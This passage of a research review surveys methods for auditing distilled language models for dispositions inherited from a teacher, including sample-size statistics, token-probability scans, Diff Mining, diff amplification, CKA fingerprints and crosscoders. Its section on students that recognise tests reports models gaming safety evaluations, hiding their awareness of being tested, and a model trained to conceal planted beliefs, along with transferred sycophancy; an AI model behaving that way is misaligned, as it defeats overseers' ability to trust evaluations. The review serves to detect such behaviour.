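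In this invented example, each number is the rise over the base model, in percentage points, in how often a student names the animal.

| Student of a teacher that loves | Cats | Owls | Wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| Owls | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Wolves | 3 | 2 | 8 |

If the teachers passed on their preferences, the diagonal entries should be higher than the others in their columns. The wolf student's preference for wolves rose by 8 points, but the other two students, whose teachers did not love wolves, rose by 8 and 7 points in the same column. Training on numbers apparently makes this base model favour wolves, regardless of which teacher wrote the numbers.

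A simple statistical model separates these influences by treating each cell as the sum of an overall average, a row effect (some students drift more on everything), a column effect (some traits rise in every student), random noise and an extra amount γ that applies only to the diagonal cells. When every cell is filled, the best estimate of γ is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells, which here is 10.3 − 3.8 = 6.5 points. This estimate is lower because it includes the failed wolf transfer; reporting cats alone would have given 14.

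Three traits are too few for a firm conclusion. Three students can be paired with three traits in only six ways, so the correct pairing would have the highest total one time in six by chance. With five traits there are 120 pairings, and the chance falls to one in 120. The number of tests grows with the square of the number of traits, but researchers can skip some of the tests that check a student for another student's trait. Testing each of 20 students for its own trait and four others takes 100 tests instead of 400.

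The estimate describes a method of training students, averaged over traits, so it cannot show whether a particular student inherited a trait. The columns are useful to an auditor who suspects a single student, because they show how far each trait drifts in students that had no reason to acquire it.

### How many answers a test needs

A short test can miss a disposition that rarely shows in the student's answers. If a student shows a behaviour in a fraction p of its answers, the chance of not seeing it in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 answers, this chance falls below 5% when n reaches 2,995, which is ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) rounded up.

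The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate when an auditor sees no instances. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 answers without an instance, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000, below about 0.1%.

These bounds apply only to the kind of prompt in the test. Suppose a student expresses a preference in 5% of its answers about animals and in no others, and one prompt in 50 in a general test is about animals. The overall rate is then one in 1,000, so the general test needs 2,995 answers, while a test with only animal questions needs 59. Evidence from the activations about which topics to test can therefore greatly reduce the number of answers needed.

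The answers must also be independent. If the student always chooses its most likely next token, as in Tang and Yen's tests, repeating a question produces the same answer each time. Random sampling helps, but answers to the same prompt still tend to be similar. With 100 prompts, 30 answers to each, and a correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same prompt, the 3,000 answers carry about as much information as 3,000/(1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 440 independent answers.

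Most dispositions also occur at some rate in clean students, so the auditor has to detect a difference between two rates. By a standard approximation, the auditor needs about a dozen answers from each student for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 from each.

Collecting more answers from one student makes the estimate for that student more precise, but it does not measure how much scores vary between students. When Tang and Yen retrained students with only the random seed changed, harm avoidance differed significantly in 5 of 12 comparisons, by 4 to 9 points. A suspect that scores 6 points below a single clean student may therefore differ from it only because of the seed, however many scenarios the test contains. The auditor needs several clean students to measure this variation.

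### Searching for an unknown disposition

An auditor who doesn't know which disposition to look for will test for many, and each test adds another chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that a student with none of these dispositions fails at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each probability has to be 0.25% or lower. Holm's method, which Tang and Yen used, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest probability with 5%/20, the next smallest with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first probability above its threshold.

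A stricter threshold requires comparing the suspect with many more clean students. If the suspect is clean, it has a one in 20 chance of scoring higher on a given trait than 19 clean students. Without assumptions about how scores are distributed, lowering that chance to 0.25% would take 399 clean students. A design that needs only 19 puts them in one group with the suspect and finds, for each of the 20 models, the trait on which it scores furthest above the group's average, measured in standard deviations. The auditor flags the suspect only if its largest deviation is the largest in the group. This keeps the false-positive rate at 5% however many traits the test includes, but a weak disposition is harder to detect because it has to exceed the largest chance deviation on any trait in the other 19 models.

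Repeating the test with new prompts shows whether a result came from a lucky sample of answers, but it doesn't rule out accidental drift during training. A clean student that has drifted towards dragons will favour them on the new prompts too.

### Students that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a student behaves the same way in a test as in real use, but current models can often tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each family of closed models the newest did best. Chinese models, which include many of the open models researchers use as students, have caught up quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that their recognition of tests rose from near zero in a few months.

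A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, testers at the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching the student's answers for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases in which it recognised a test.

Models that recognise a test may not behave differently in it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a gap of more than 1 percent in compliance. More recent models may react more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it describes as very tentative, on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line stating that the task was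 part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for significantly improved or worsened the results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 for giving little indication of whether awareness of being tested made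 the model behave better or worse, although the report linked that awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts.

Comparing the suspect with a clean student only partly corrects for test recognition. If the suspect misbehaves in 30% of real conversations and the clean student in 10%, and both halve their rates when they recognise a test, the auditor sees 15% and 5% and can still tell them apart. If both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test, the auditor sees no difference. A student might also inherit its teacher's habit of behaving well under observation, which would hide the disposition in the suspect but leave the clean student's behaviour unchanged. The auditor can reduce these risks by drawing prompts from real use, and can check whether both students recognise tests equally well by asking them to distinguish test records from real ones. A student has no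 evident reason to hide a taste in animals, so hiding is a smaller concern there than for a willingness to accept harm.

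## Scanning a student's output probabilities

If a student names the owl once in 3,000 answers, an auditor needs about 9,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor with access to the model's full next-token probabilities can read that 1 in 3,000 probability from a single prompt. This works well for students that have inherited a preference for one word, but less well for sycophancy, a habit of agreeing with the user, because no single token indicates it.

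### Comparing every token with clean students

Madl designed a scan that needs clean students but neither the teacher nor a candidate trait. The test cases were students that had inherited a preference for one word, such as "seven", although training left that word out of the comparison with the teacher. The scan has three steps:

1. Give the suspect neutral prompts and record the probability of every token in the vocabulary.
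2. For each token, measure how unusual its probability is compared with the clean students.
3. Take the most raised token and flag the student if this token is more unusual than almost any token in a clean student.

Suppose that "seven" has an average probability of 0.00007 in the clean students, with a standard deviation of 0.00002, and a probability of 0.0003 in the suspect. The suspect's probability is then 11.5 standard deviations above the average. A common word such as "the" might rise from 0.04 to 0.05, a far larger absolute increase, but if its standard deviation is 0.01, it has risen by only one standard deviation. Without the clean students, the auditor could not tell which of the two changes was unusual.

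The third step corrects for the number of comparisons. Pythia, one of the two model families in the test, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If the auditor tested each token separately at a 5% false-positive rate, the test would wrongly flag about 2,500 tokens in every clean student. Madl instead scored how unusual each token was in each clean student compared with the other clean students, took the highest score from each student, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. This threshold already accounts for searching the whole vocabulary, so it needs no further correction.

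The AUROC was 0.999 for Pythia students and 0.996 for Qwen3.5 students. In both families, the favoured word was among the five tokens raised the most in 32 of 32 students. These figures include students that had barely acquired the preference. After a single training step, they gave the favoured word a probability of about 0.0003, five times the base model's level.

A larger run with 60 Pythia students and 30 clean ones again had an AUROC of 0.999. It wrongly flagged two of the 30 clean students, a false-positive rate of 0.067, slightly above the intended 0.05. With so few clean students, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 1% to 22%. The threshold is also imprecise, because the 95th percentile of 30 values depends on the highest one or two.

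Identifying the word was harder in this run, which used a version of the score that takes account of tokens similar to the one being scored. The favoured word was in the top five in 80% of students. All the misses involved the same word, which ranked between 6th and 16th, even in some students that had acquired a strong preference for it. An auditor who read the top 20 tokens would have found it every time.

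### Why leaving out the word does not hide it

The scan detects an inherited preference for "seven" that inspection of the training data misses. Leaving "seven" out of training removes it from the targets that the student learns to match. But if the student has inherited the preference, its own probability of writing "seven" has gone up, and the scan measures that probability directly.

Word filters therefore give little assurance about the finished student. Madl excluded from training the 55 single-token terms on a public blocklist of 403 offensive terms. All five of the listed words chosen as test traits still transferred, with probabilities 1,000 to 100,000 times their original level. In another experiment, the favoured words were ten brand names. Their probability rose to 0.40 on average, and the students named the favoured brand in free-text responses to all 28 neutral prompts, while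 the base model never did. A simple behavioural test would also detect such a strong preference, so the scan's advantage is in detecting preferences too weak to show up in a reasonable number of answers.

These traits suit the scan unusually well because each is defined as a single token with a raised probability on neutral prompts. A name that takes several tokens is harder to identify, because only its first token transferred and the auditor might see just a fragment, such as the opening syllable. A preference that appears only when someone asks about animals might not raise any token on neutral prompts, so the auditor would have to include questions about animals.

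In an experiment closer to the owl one, Madl trained students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite digit, again leaving that digit out of the training targets. The digit's probability rose to 0.017, about 110 times the base model's level. The scan had detected much weaker preferences in other students, but Madl used the digit students to test a different tool, which edits the output matrix. Unlike an owl, a favourite digit is also closely related to the numbers in the training data.

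### Confirming and removing the trait

A language model scores candidate words using vectors, which together form its output matrix. The teacher's single-word preferences reach the student because related words have similar vectors. Madl's edit removes this similarity for the favoured word only.

Suppose the final activation has two units, the vector for "eight" is (2, 0) and the vector for "seven" is (1.5, 1). Training that favours "eight" shifts the activation by (1, 0), which raises the score of "eight" by 2 and the score of "seven" by 1.5. The edit removes the part of the "seven" vector that lies along the "eight" vector, leaving (0, 1), so the same shift no longer changes the score of "seven". The model can still write "seven" when the context moves the activation along the second unit.

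In Pythia-410M, the edit lowered the probability of the favoured word from about 0.5 to below 0.001. The model predicted ordinary text as well as before, and its most likely next token stayed the same at every position tested. Removing the same number of random directions from the word's vector had no effect. In a model 17 times larger, the edit lowered the probability from 0.54 to 0.0000004, while removing random directions left it at 0.54.

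If the targeted edit returns a flagged token to its normal level and an edit along a random direction does not, this is evidence that the student's preference depends on the token's similarity to its neighbours. It is not proof, because the targeted edit also shortens the token's vector, which makes the student less likely to predict the token in general. Madl therefore created the preference without a biased teacher. A student trained on the base model's own predictions, with some extra probability given to the neighbours of a chosen token, gave the chosen token a probability of up to 0.13. When the extra probability went to unrelated tokens of similar frequency, the chosen token's probability stayed at or below 0.0002.

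The edit also worked on the students trained on number sequences, reducing the favourite digit's probability to zero. Madl doesn't claim that preferences transfer through such data mainly because of similarity between word vectors. Divergence tokens, like those Tang and Yen examined, may account for more of the transfer.

An auditor can edit only tokens that the scan has already found. Madl tried to block every such preference at once by spreading the vectors in the output matrix more evenly, but the model lost its ability to predict text before the preference weakened.

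Madl released the scan and the edit as a tool called distill-lint. It can run on just the student and its base model, but it needs clean students to set a false-positive rate. Madl also made the student-to-base comparison for the released model OLMo-2. Madl describes a result from a single student and base model as triage rather than a verdict.

### Sycophancy: an alarm without a name

Sycophancy is harder to measure than a favourite word, because a model that says "yes" more often to everything is not necessarily sycophantic. Madl measured how much more the student agreed with false claims than the base model did, then subtracted the same difference for true claims. If agreement rises by 9 units on false claims and 2 on true ones, the score is 7. A student that has only become more agreeable in general shows the same rise on both and scores zero.

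The teacher was a version of Gemma-3-1B that Madl had trained to agree with users' claims and to answer other questions neutrally. When a user made a false claim about a fact the model knew, the original model was about 180 times as likely to correct the user as to agree. After training, it was about four million times as likely to agree. The student then learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, excluding those for words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong".

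The student still acquired an average of 0.63 of the teacher's effect over three training runs (range 0.60 to 0.67). Its training prompts contained factual claims, so it could learn how the teacher responds to a claim even without the words that most directly express agreement. This is a weaker form of hidden transfer than in the owl experiment, where the training data had nothing to do with animals.

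When Madl ran the scan on a sycophantic student, it flagged the student as anomalous, but the tokens whose probabilities rose most did not explain the anomaly. Editing those tokens' vectors left the sycophancy unchanged. The scan did work on this model, since it ranked the favoured word first in a student trained to prefer a particular word. The table compares the two kinds of trait.

| Test | Preference for one word | Sycophancy |
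|---|---|---|
| Also leaving similar words out of training | Probability falls from 0.49 to 0.03 | Share of teacher's effect falls from 0.63 to 0.59 |
| Scan of the finished student | Flags the student and usually reveals the word | Flags the student but does not reveal the behaviour |
| Editing the vectors of flagged tokens | Removes the preference | Has no effect |

The first row suggests that the edit fails because sycophancy does not depend much on the similarity between agreement words and their neighbours. Madl also left out up to 1,000 tokens that predicted whether the teacher would agree, along with their neighbours, and the behaviour still transferred.

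Swapping parts between the student and the base model showed that the student's layers determine whether it agrees with the user, and its output matrix only converts the result into words. A model with the student's layers and the base model's output matrix was as sycophantic as the student, while the reverse combination was hardly sycophantic. Madl found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B, and also for the opposite habit of contradicting the user regardless of the truth. These results rest on about 20 test facts.

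The alarm is still somewhat useful because it gives the auditor a reason to test this student's behaviour more thoroughly than other students'. A set of true and false claims would then expose the sycophancy, since Madl measured it that way, but only if the auditor thought to test for it. A clean scan also does not rule out behaviours that depend on a trigger.

### Diff Mining

Diff Mining, a method from August 2026, also reads the whole distribution, but it compares the student with the base model and requires no clean students. It uses logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. With the recommended settings, it works as follows:

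1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the base model's logit from the student's for every token, and keep the 100 tokens that rose most.
3. Rank the tokens by the share of positions at which they were among those 100.

Counting appearances works better than averaging the differences, which gave noisy results or no results. In a model trained on false facts about cakes, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, although presumably few of the web pages had anything to do with baking. The logit of "Applied", a word with no clear connection to the training, rose at 20,179 positions.

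Some online services return log-probabilities instead of logits. The ranking is the same with either, because the conversion subtracts a constant from every token's logit at a position, which shifts the difference between the models equally for all tokens. It is a more serious problem if a service returns only the five or so most likely tokens, because the auditor can't compute most of the differences when the two models' lists share few tokens.

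In a comparison by its developers, Diff Mining did significantly better than the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) on two measures. A language model judged how many of each method's tokens were relevant to the training, and an AI agent used the tokens to infer the training's purpose. The tests used versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the false cake facts. One version had seen only cake documents. The hardest had seen twice as much ordinary text as cake documents, which makes the planted change harder to detect. (A smaller fine-tuning set also weakens ADL's signal, according to *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, a summary of the ADL study.)

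The comparison used ADL's logit lens rather than Patchscope, which had given ADL stronger results, so it doesn't show that Diff Mining beats ADL at its best. It also covered only one subject, which was stated openly in the training documents.

Ordinary text in the training mix reduced the probabilities of cake-related tokens and in many cases raised those of pornographic ones. The developers suggest that this happens because web text contains such language, or because further training on it undoes an earlier suppression of those words. An auditor who saw the list could easily mistake this side effect of the data for an unwanted disposition. A control model trained on the same web text without the cake documents would show which words to ignore.

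### Diff Mining on the cat student

The only subliminal student in the Diff Mining tests was the cat-loving one from Cloud and colleagues, which researchers had already used to test ADL and Delta-Crosscoder. The token "cats" ranked first and was among the 100 most raised tokens at 11.7% of positions. Thirteen of the top 20 tokens were related to cats or pets, including "kitten", "kitty" and "furry". The list makes the student's preference more obvious than ADL's tokens did, without any steering or questions.

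The rest of the list shows why the percentages are unreliable evidence. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so if each position's 100 tokens were drawn from it at random, any given token would appear at about 0.07% of positions. "Cats" appears far more often than that, but so does ";base", a meaningless fragment of computer code, at 11.4%. The cat words stand out because so many of them have related meanings. A clean student would probably produce code fragments too, but nobody has shown that it would not also produce a cluster of related words by accident.

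### Many hidden preferences at once

In a harder test, Diff Mining examined a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about what reward models prefer. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training had taught the model to conceal these beliefs.

Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "AI" ranked first, at 60.6% of positions, which fits the common theme. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another belief, were also in the top ten. The tokens found depended on the probe text. Multilingual text brought out colour names, which match a belief about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems brought out "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor should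 therefore run the method on several kinds of text.

The result is impressive for a method that never asks the model any questions, but the developers knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. The beliefs covered such varied subjects that general words like "math" and "tech" were likely to match at least one. The tokens also identify a subject but not a behaviour. "Iron", "copper" and "atomic" point to chemistry, but an auditor would be unlikely to guess from them that the model inserts atomic numbers in brackets after the names of elements.

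When a model has several planted changes, their tokens appear mixed in one list. A variant of Diff Mining is designed to separate them by grouping tokens that rise at the same positions. On a model with two planted changes, the developers asked for five groups, and two of these contained only word endings or words with the same spacing and capitalisation, so the auditor still has to decide which groups are meaningful.

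### Turning the difference back into text

A list of tokens is a poor description of a habit like sycophancy. The auditor can instead exaggerate the difference between the two models and let the student write. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes this for behaviours too rare for ordinary tests to catch. For every token, the method computes

amplified logit = student's logit + α × (student's logit − base model's logit),

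then samples the next token from the amplified logits. The auditor chooses α, which sets the strength of the exaggeration.

Suppose the base model gives "cat" a probability of 1% and the student gives it 2%, while the probabilities of all other tokens have shrunk in proportion. Setting α = 4 doubles the student's probability for "cat" four more times, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 then brings it to about 25%, so the preference appears in about one answer in four instead of one in 50.

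*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) uses a second round of distillation for a similar purpose. It trains a prefix, a block of stored values that the model processes like earlier text, to capture the difference between the suspect model's output probabilities and the base model's. The prefix strengthens hidden preferences for particular brands, organisations or viewpoints until they show in the generated text.

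Amplified text could help detect the sycophantic student, since a reply can show agreement with a false claim even if no single token does. But the prompts would still have to contain claims. Amplification also exaggerates everything else that training changed, so the auditor would need to amplify several clean students in the same way for comparison.

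## What the tools report on released models

Released models contain no planted disposition to check a tool against, and nobody has a full list of the dispositions in a model like Qwen3-8B or knows where each one came from. The tools have still found real differences between released models, including political leanings and a habit of refusing requests over copyright. But the studies described here did not trace any of these differences to a teacher. High CKA is not good evidence of inheritance, because it is common between models with no common ancestor.

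### CKA between models with no common origin

Several methods for proving that one model descends from another rely on CKA. One of them, REEF, runs 200 questions through both models and compares the activations of each question's last token at layer 18. A CKA of at least 0.5 counts as a sign of common origin.

Tang, Wu and colleagues tested whether unrelated models score below that threshold. They chose seven pretrained models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families, none of which derives from another. Even with debiased CKA, the 21 pairs averaged 0.69, and none scored below 0.61. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which come from the same company and may share training data, had the highest score at 0.798. But Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, scored nearly as high at 0.774.

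To see how much of this similarity comes from architecture, the researchers gave all seven models new random weights and repeated the measurement. Most pairs then scored between 0.31 and 0.54, and the average fell to 0.46. Untrained networks evidently respond somewhat similarly to the same texts, perhaps because questions that share words produce similar activations. Training raises the similarity further, and the researchers suggest that models trained on similar text for similar purposes learn to represent it similarly.

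They then applied REEF's procedure with debiased CKA to the base and instruct versions of each model, which gave seven related pairs and 84 unrelated ones. Related pairs averaged 0.801 and unrelated pairs 0.646, but the two groups overlapped. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 0.674 with its own instruct version, so no threshold classifies both pairs correctly.

Because of this overlap, a high score does not prove descent. In a larger test with 56 models, REEF correctly classified all 98 related pairs but also classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related. A higher threshold would have reduced the false positives, since the average score was 0.889 for related pairs and 0.728 for unrelated pairs.

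A low score does not rule out descent. Researchers cut Llama-2-7B down to 1.3 billion parameters, then trained the smaller model further, using conversations in the last stage. It scored 0.42 against Llama-2-7B, below REEF's threshold.

### Fingerprints that ignore what a model has learned

Even when CKA identifies a descendant, it reveals little about what the descendant has learned. The table shows scores between Llama-2-7B and five models made by training it further. The last column gives scores for TrFP, an alternative that Tang, Wu and colleagues developed.

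| Model | Further training, in tokens | REEF (CKA) | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million | 0.9978 | 0.9996 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.9997 | 0.9998 |
| Chinese-Llama-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.9993 | 0.9995 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.9950 | 0.9993 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.9979 | 0.9995 |

Llemma, a mathematics model, had 700 billion tokens of further training, 140,000 times as much as the finance model, yet its CKA with Llama-2 was 0.998, no lower than the finance model's. A preference acquired from 10,000 number sequences is therefore unlikely to show up in the score. These scores use ordinary CKA with 200 probes, so small-sample bias inflates them, but an auditor who followed the published procedure would get the same numbers.

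TrFP compares the way activations change from layer to layer. For each probe and each layer it records three numbers:

1. the length of the change the layer makes, divided by the length of the activation that enters it;
2. the difference between this ratio and the previous layer's;
3. the distance between the activation that leaves the layer and the one that entered the first layer.

If a layer receives an activation of length 5 and adds a vector of length 1, the first number is 1/5 = 0.2. If the first number was 0.3 at the previous layer, the second number is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. TrFP subtracts the average over the probes at each layer, puts the three numbers on a common scale and computes the cosine between the two models' results for each probe. The score is the average of these cosines, and the threshold is again 0.5.

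TrFP correctly classified all 98 related pairs (average score 0.887) and all 672 unrelated pairs (average score 0.248). The result is less certain than it looks, because the unrelated pairs come from only seven families, which can be paired in 21 ways.

TrFP could still help an auditor who needs a student's base model for the activation shift or a crosscoder but doesn't know which model it is. It can't help detect the disposition itself, because a good fingerprint has to stay the same through fine-tuning. The test also doesn't show whether TrFP can identify a teacher. The 56 models included distilled ones, but the researchers grouped them by family with the others and gave no separate results.

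### A student and its teachers before distillation

*Latent-MOPD* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured CKA between a student and six prospective teachers before the student had learned from any of them. The student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had itself been produced by earlier distillation. Three of the teachers had the same size and lineage as the student, and other groups had trained them further with reinforcement learning, one each for mathematics, code and logic. The comparison used 24,568 token positions, far more than the number of units in a layer, so small-sample bias should be slight.

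CKA between the student and these three teachers averaged 0.987 to 0.992 over the first 25 of the 28 layers and fell to between 0.886 and 0.930 at the last layer. Here the scores can only reflect common ancestry, though an auditor who saw such scores after distillation might take them as a sign that the student had inherited its teachers' dispositions.

The models also behaved very differently despite their high CKA scores. The student solved 29.2% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while the mathematics teacher solved 56.5%. On a set of logic puzzles, the student scored 24.6% and the logic teacher 52.8%. CKA stayed near 0.99 through most of the network even though each teacher's share of correct answers was about twice the student's, so it could easily stay that high when a preference or an attitude changes.

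The other three teachers had 7 billion parameters, and their CKA with the student varied greatly by layer. It dropped to about 0.12 at layer 13, was high again by layer 21 and ended between 0.54 and 0.64. The three curves are similar, but one of these teachers is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the other two derive from it, so they amount to little more than one independent case. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the 1.5B student both learned from DeepSeek-R1, as their names indicate, but their middle layers were still not similar by this measure.

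Part of the drop comes from a few units with very large activations. When Fang and colleagues set the 1% of units with the largest average activations to zero, the minimum rose from 0.12 to between 0.43 and 0.45. The same pair of models can therefore look almost unrelated or closely related, depending on the layer and how the auditor treats a few dozen units. This also makes scores from different studies hard to compare.

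### A crosscoder for models of different designs

CKA can only measure a difference between two models' representations, but a crosscoder can describe it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used one to compare released models of different designs, first Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, then GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Such models often split text into different tokens. One may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". To match them up, the researchers extended the shorter piece until both covered the same text, then used the activation at the last token of each. This aligned more than 99% of a sample of 1,000 texts.

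Their version, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, counters the tendency of crosscoders to favour latents that describe both models. It reserves 6,554 of its 131,072 latents for each model and shares the other 117,964. A reserved latent reads the activations of only one model and helps to reconstruct only that model, so it does not have to compete with shared latents. Its direction in the other model is exactly zero, so researchers do not need to rank latents by the lengths of their two directions.

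But the size of the reserve is fixed in advance. Two nearly identical models would also get 6,554 reserved latents each, and training would put most of them to use. The number of reserved latents in use therefore does not measure how much two models differ.

The table shows the main latents that the researchers found and how steering with them changed the models' answers.

| Model | Subject of the latent | When amplified | When suppressed |
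|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square | More truthful answers where the model normally refuses |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of American superiority | No interpretable effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refuses even a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | Attempts texts it would normally decline, mostly inaccurately |
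| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

Qwen3-8B also had separate latents for the status of Taiwan, Hong Kong, and the accusation that China's lending traps poor countries in debt. The researchers had expected political latents because of earlier work on what these models refuse to discuss. They had not known about the copyright mechanism, so it is better evidence that the method can find a disposition nobody has thought of.

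### How far the crosscoder's findings hold up

To test whether a latent was exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a linear map from that model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the latent's direction. They steered each model with its own version of the direction, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were. All the latents in the table received the highest score for exclusivity, which means the translated direction did not reproduce the effect. Prompts about other countries still produced statements about China or the United States, so the political latents do not represent propaganda or patriotism in general.

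The test examines how a model represents a subject. Llama can describe the Communist Party's positions accurately without having a direction that makes it adopt them. A strong steering effect also does not prove that a model shows the disposition in normal use. In the published example, Llama's answer was balanced without steering and became boastful only when the researchers amplified the latent. The evidence is stronger for Qwen and GPT-OSS because their unsteered answers already included the refusals.

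No false-positive rate is available for real models because nobody knows which of their concepts are exclusive to one model. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, about 50 of them exclusive to each model, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs, particularly when the dictionary was small. In most settings it also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it had placed in a reserved latent, and others matched no known concept.

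On the real models, most of the reserved latents did not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. The researchers had a language model describe what activated each latent, then used steering to test the latents whose descriptions sounded concerning. They recommend the method for initial screening, accepting extra false alarms to miss fewer differences. But if only 1% of a model's 6,554 reserved latents had a worrying description by accident, the auditor would have about 66 false leads to follow up.

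The results also varied between training runs. Over five runs with different random seeds or numbers of reserved latents, the Communist Party latent in Qwen appeared every time and the American exceptionalism latent in Llama appeared four times. The narrower Chinese political latents appeared in only two or three runs. An auditor who trained only one crosscoder could therefore miss a latent that would appear in another run.

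### Where the DeepSeek student's latent came from

DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is the only model in these comparisons whose name marks it as a student. The name indicates that DeepSeek built it on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and distilled it from the larger DeepSeek-R1-0528, so its Communist Party latent might look like a disposition inherited from the teacher.

That explanation is doubtful because Qwen3-8B has a similar latent, even though DeepSeek-R1-0528 was not its teacher. The student could have acquired its latent from Qwen's original training, from DeepSeek-R1-0528, or from both. The crosscoder compared the student only with GPT-OSS-20B, an American model that shares neither source, so the comparison could not distinguish these possibilities. The researchers make no claim about where any of their latents came from.

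The auditor could also check whether the student's starting model already had the latent. If it did, the teacher was not needed to create the latent, though it could still have strengthened it. Otherwise, the auditor would need to compare DeepSeek's student with a clean student. If only DeepSeek's student had the latent, that would be evidence that it came from the teacher.

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder seems to work less well for comparing a student with the base model it was fine-tuned from. In preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions, the researchers ran into "mirror features", a problem known from earlier crosscoders, and found that the method could have difficulty isolating what was new in the fine-tuned model.

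### Traces of chat and domain training

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which reads the average activation shift, did well on models with narrow planted changes. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues also tried it on three ordinary chat models, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, comparing each with its base model. With one exception, the tokens and steered text it produced were no more informative than those from the models' ordinary activations. The exception was at the second token position in Qwen3, where a language model marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant to chat training. These were phrases such as "on this basis" and "under the condition", which could come from chat data or equally from many other kinds of text.

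For Llama 3.2 1B, the same grader marked tokens such as "import", "def" and "package" as relevant in the model's ordinary activations, and Minder and colleagues dismissed most of these as false positives. They had given the grader only a general description of chat training, because the companies had not published the exact recipe. Almost any token can look relevant when the description is vague, and an auditor who has no particular disposition in mind can only give the grader an even vaguer description.

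Chat training changes behaviour a great deal, turning a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. If ADL finds no clear trace of changes that large, then finding none in a broadly trained student is weak evidence that the student did not inherit a disposition. Minder and colleagues conclude that their planted models leave unrealistically strong traces.

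Models trained for a particular domain fell in between. Minder and colleagues examined three versions of Qwen2.5 VL 3B, a model that reads images. Other researchers had trained one version on questions about biomedical images, one on food and one on satellite and aerial pictures. Traces of this training were almost absent from the tokens and faint in the steered text. An AI agent given only these results could still describe the training in some cases, and did clearly better than an agent that sent the models 50 prompts without using ADL.

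The first agent did worse when it was allowed five prompts. It often noted the right subject from the ADL results, then lost track of it while talking to the models. The agents could not send images, so they described pictures in words and asked both models about them, but the models gave similar answers. Minder and colleagues had more success by hand with a simpler prompt, "Tell me about this image", sent with no image attached. The base model usually refused, while the domain-trained model often described the kind of picture it had trained on.

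### Raised words in OLMo-2

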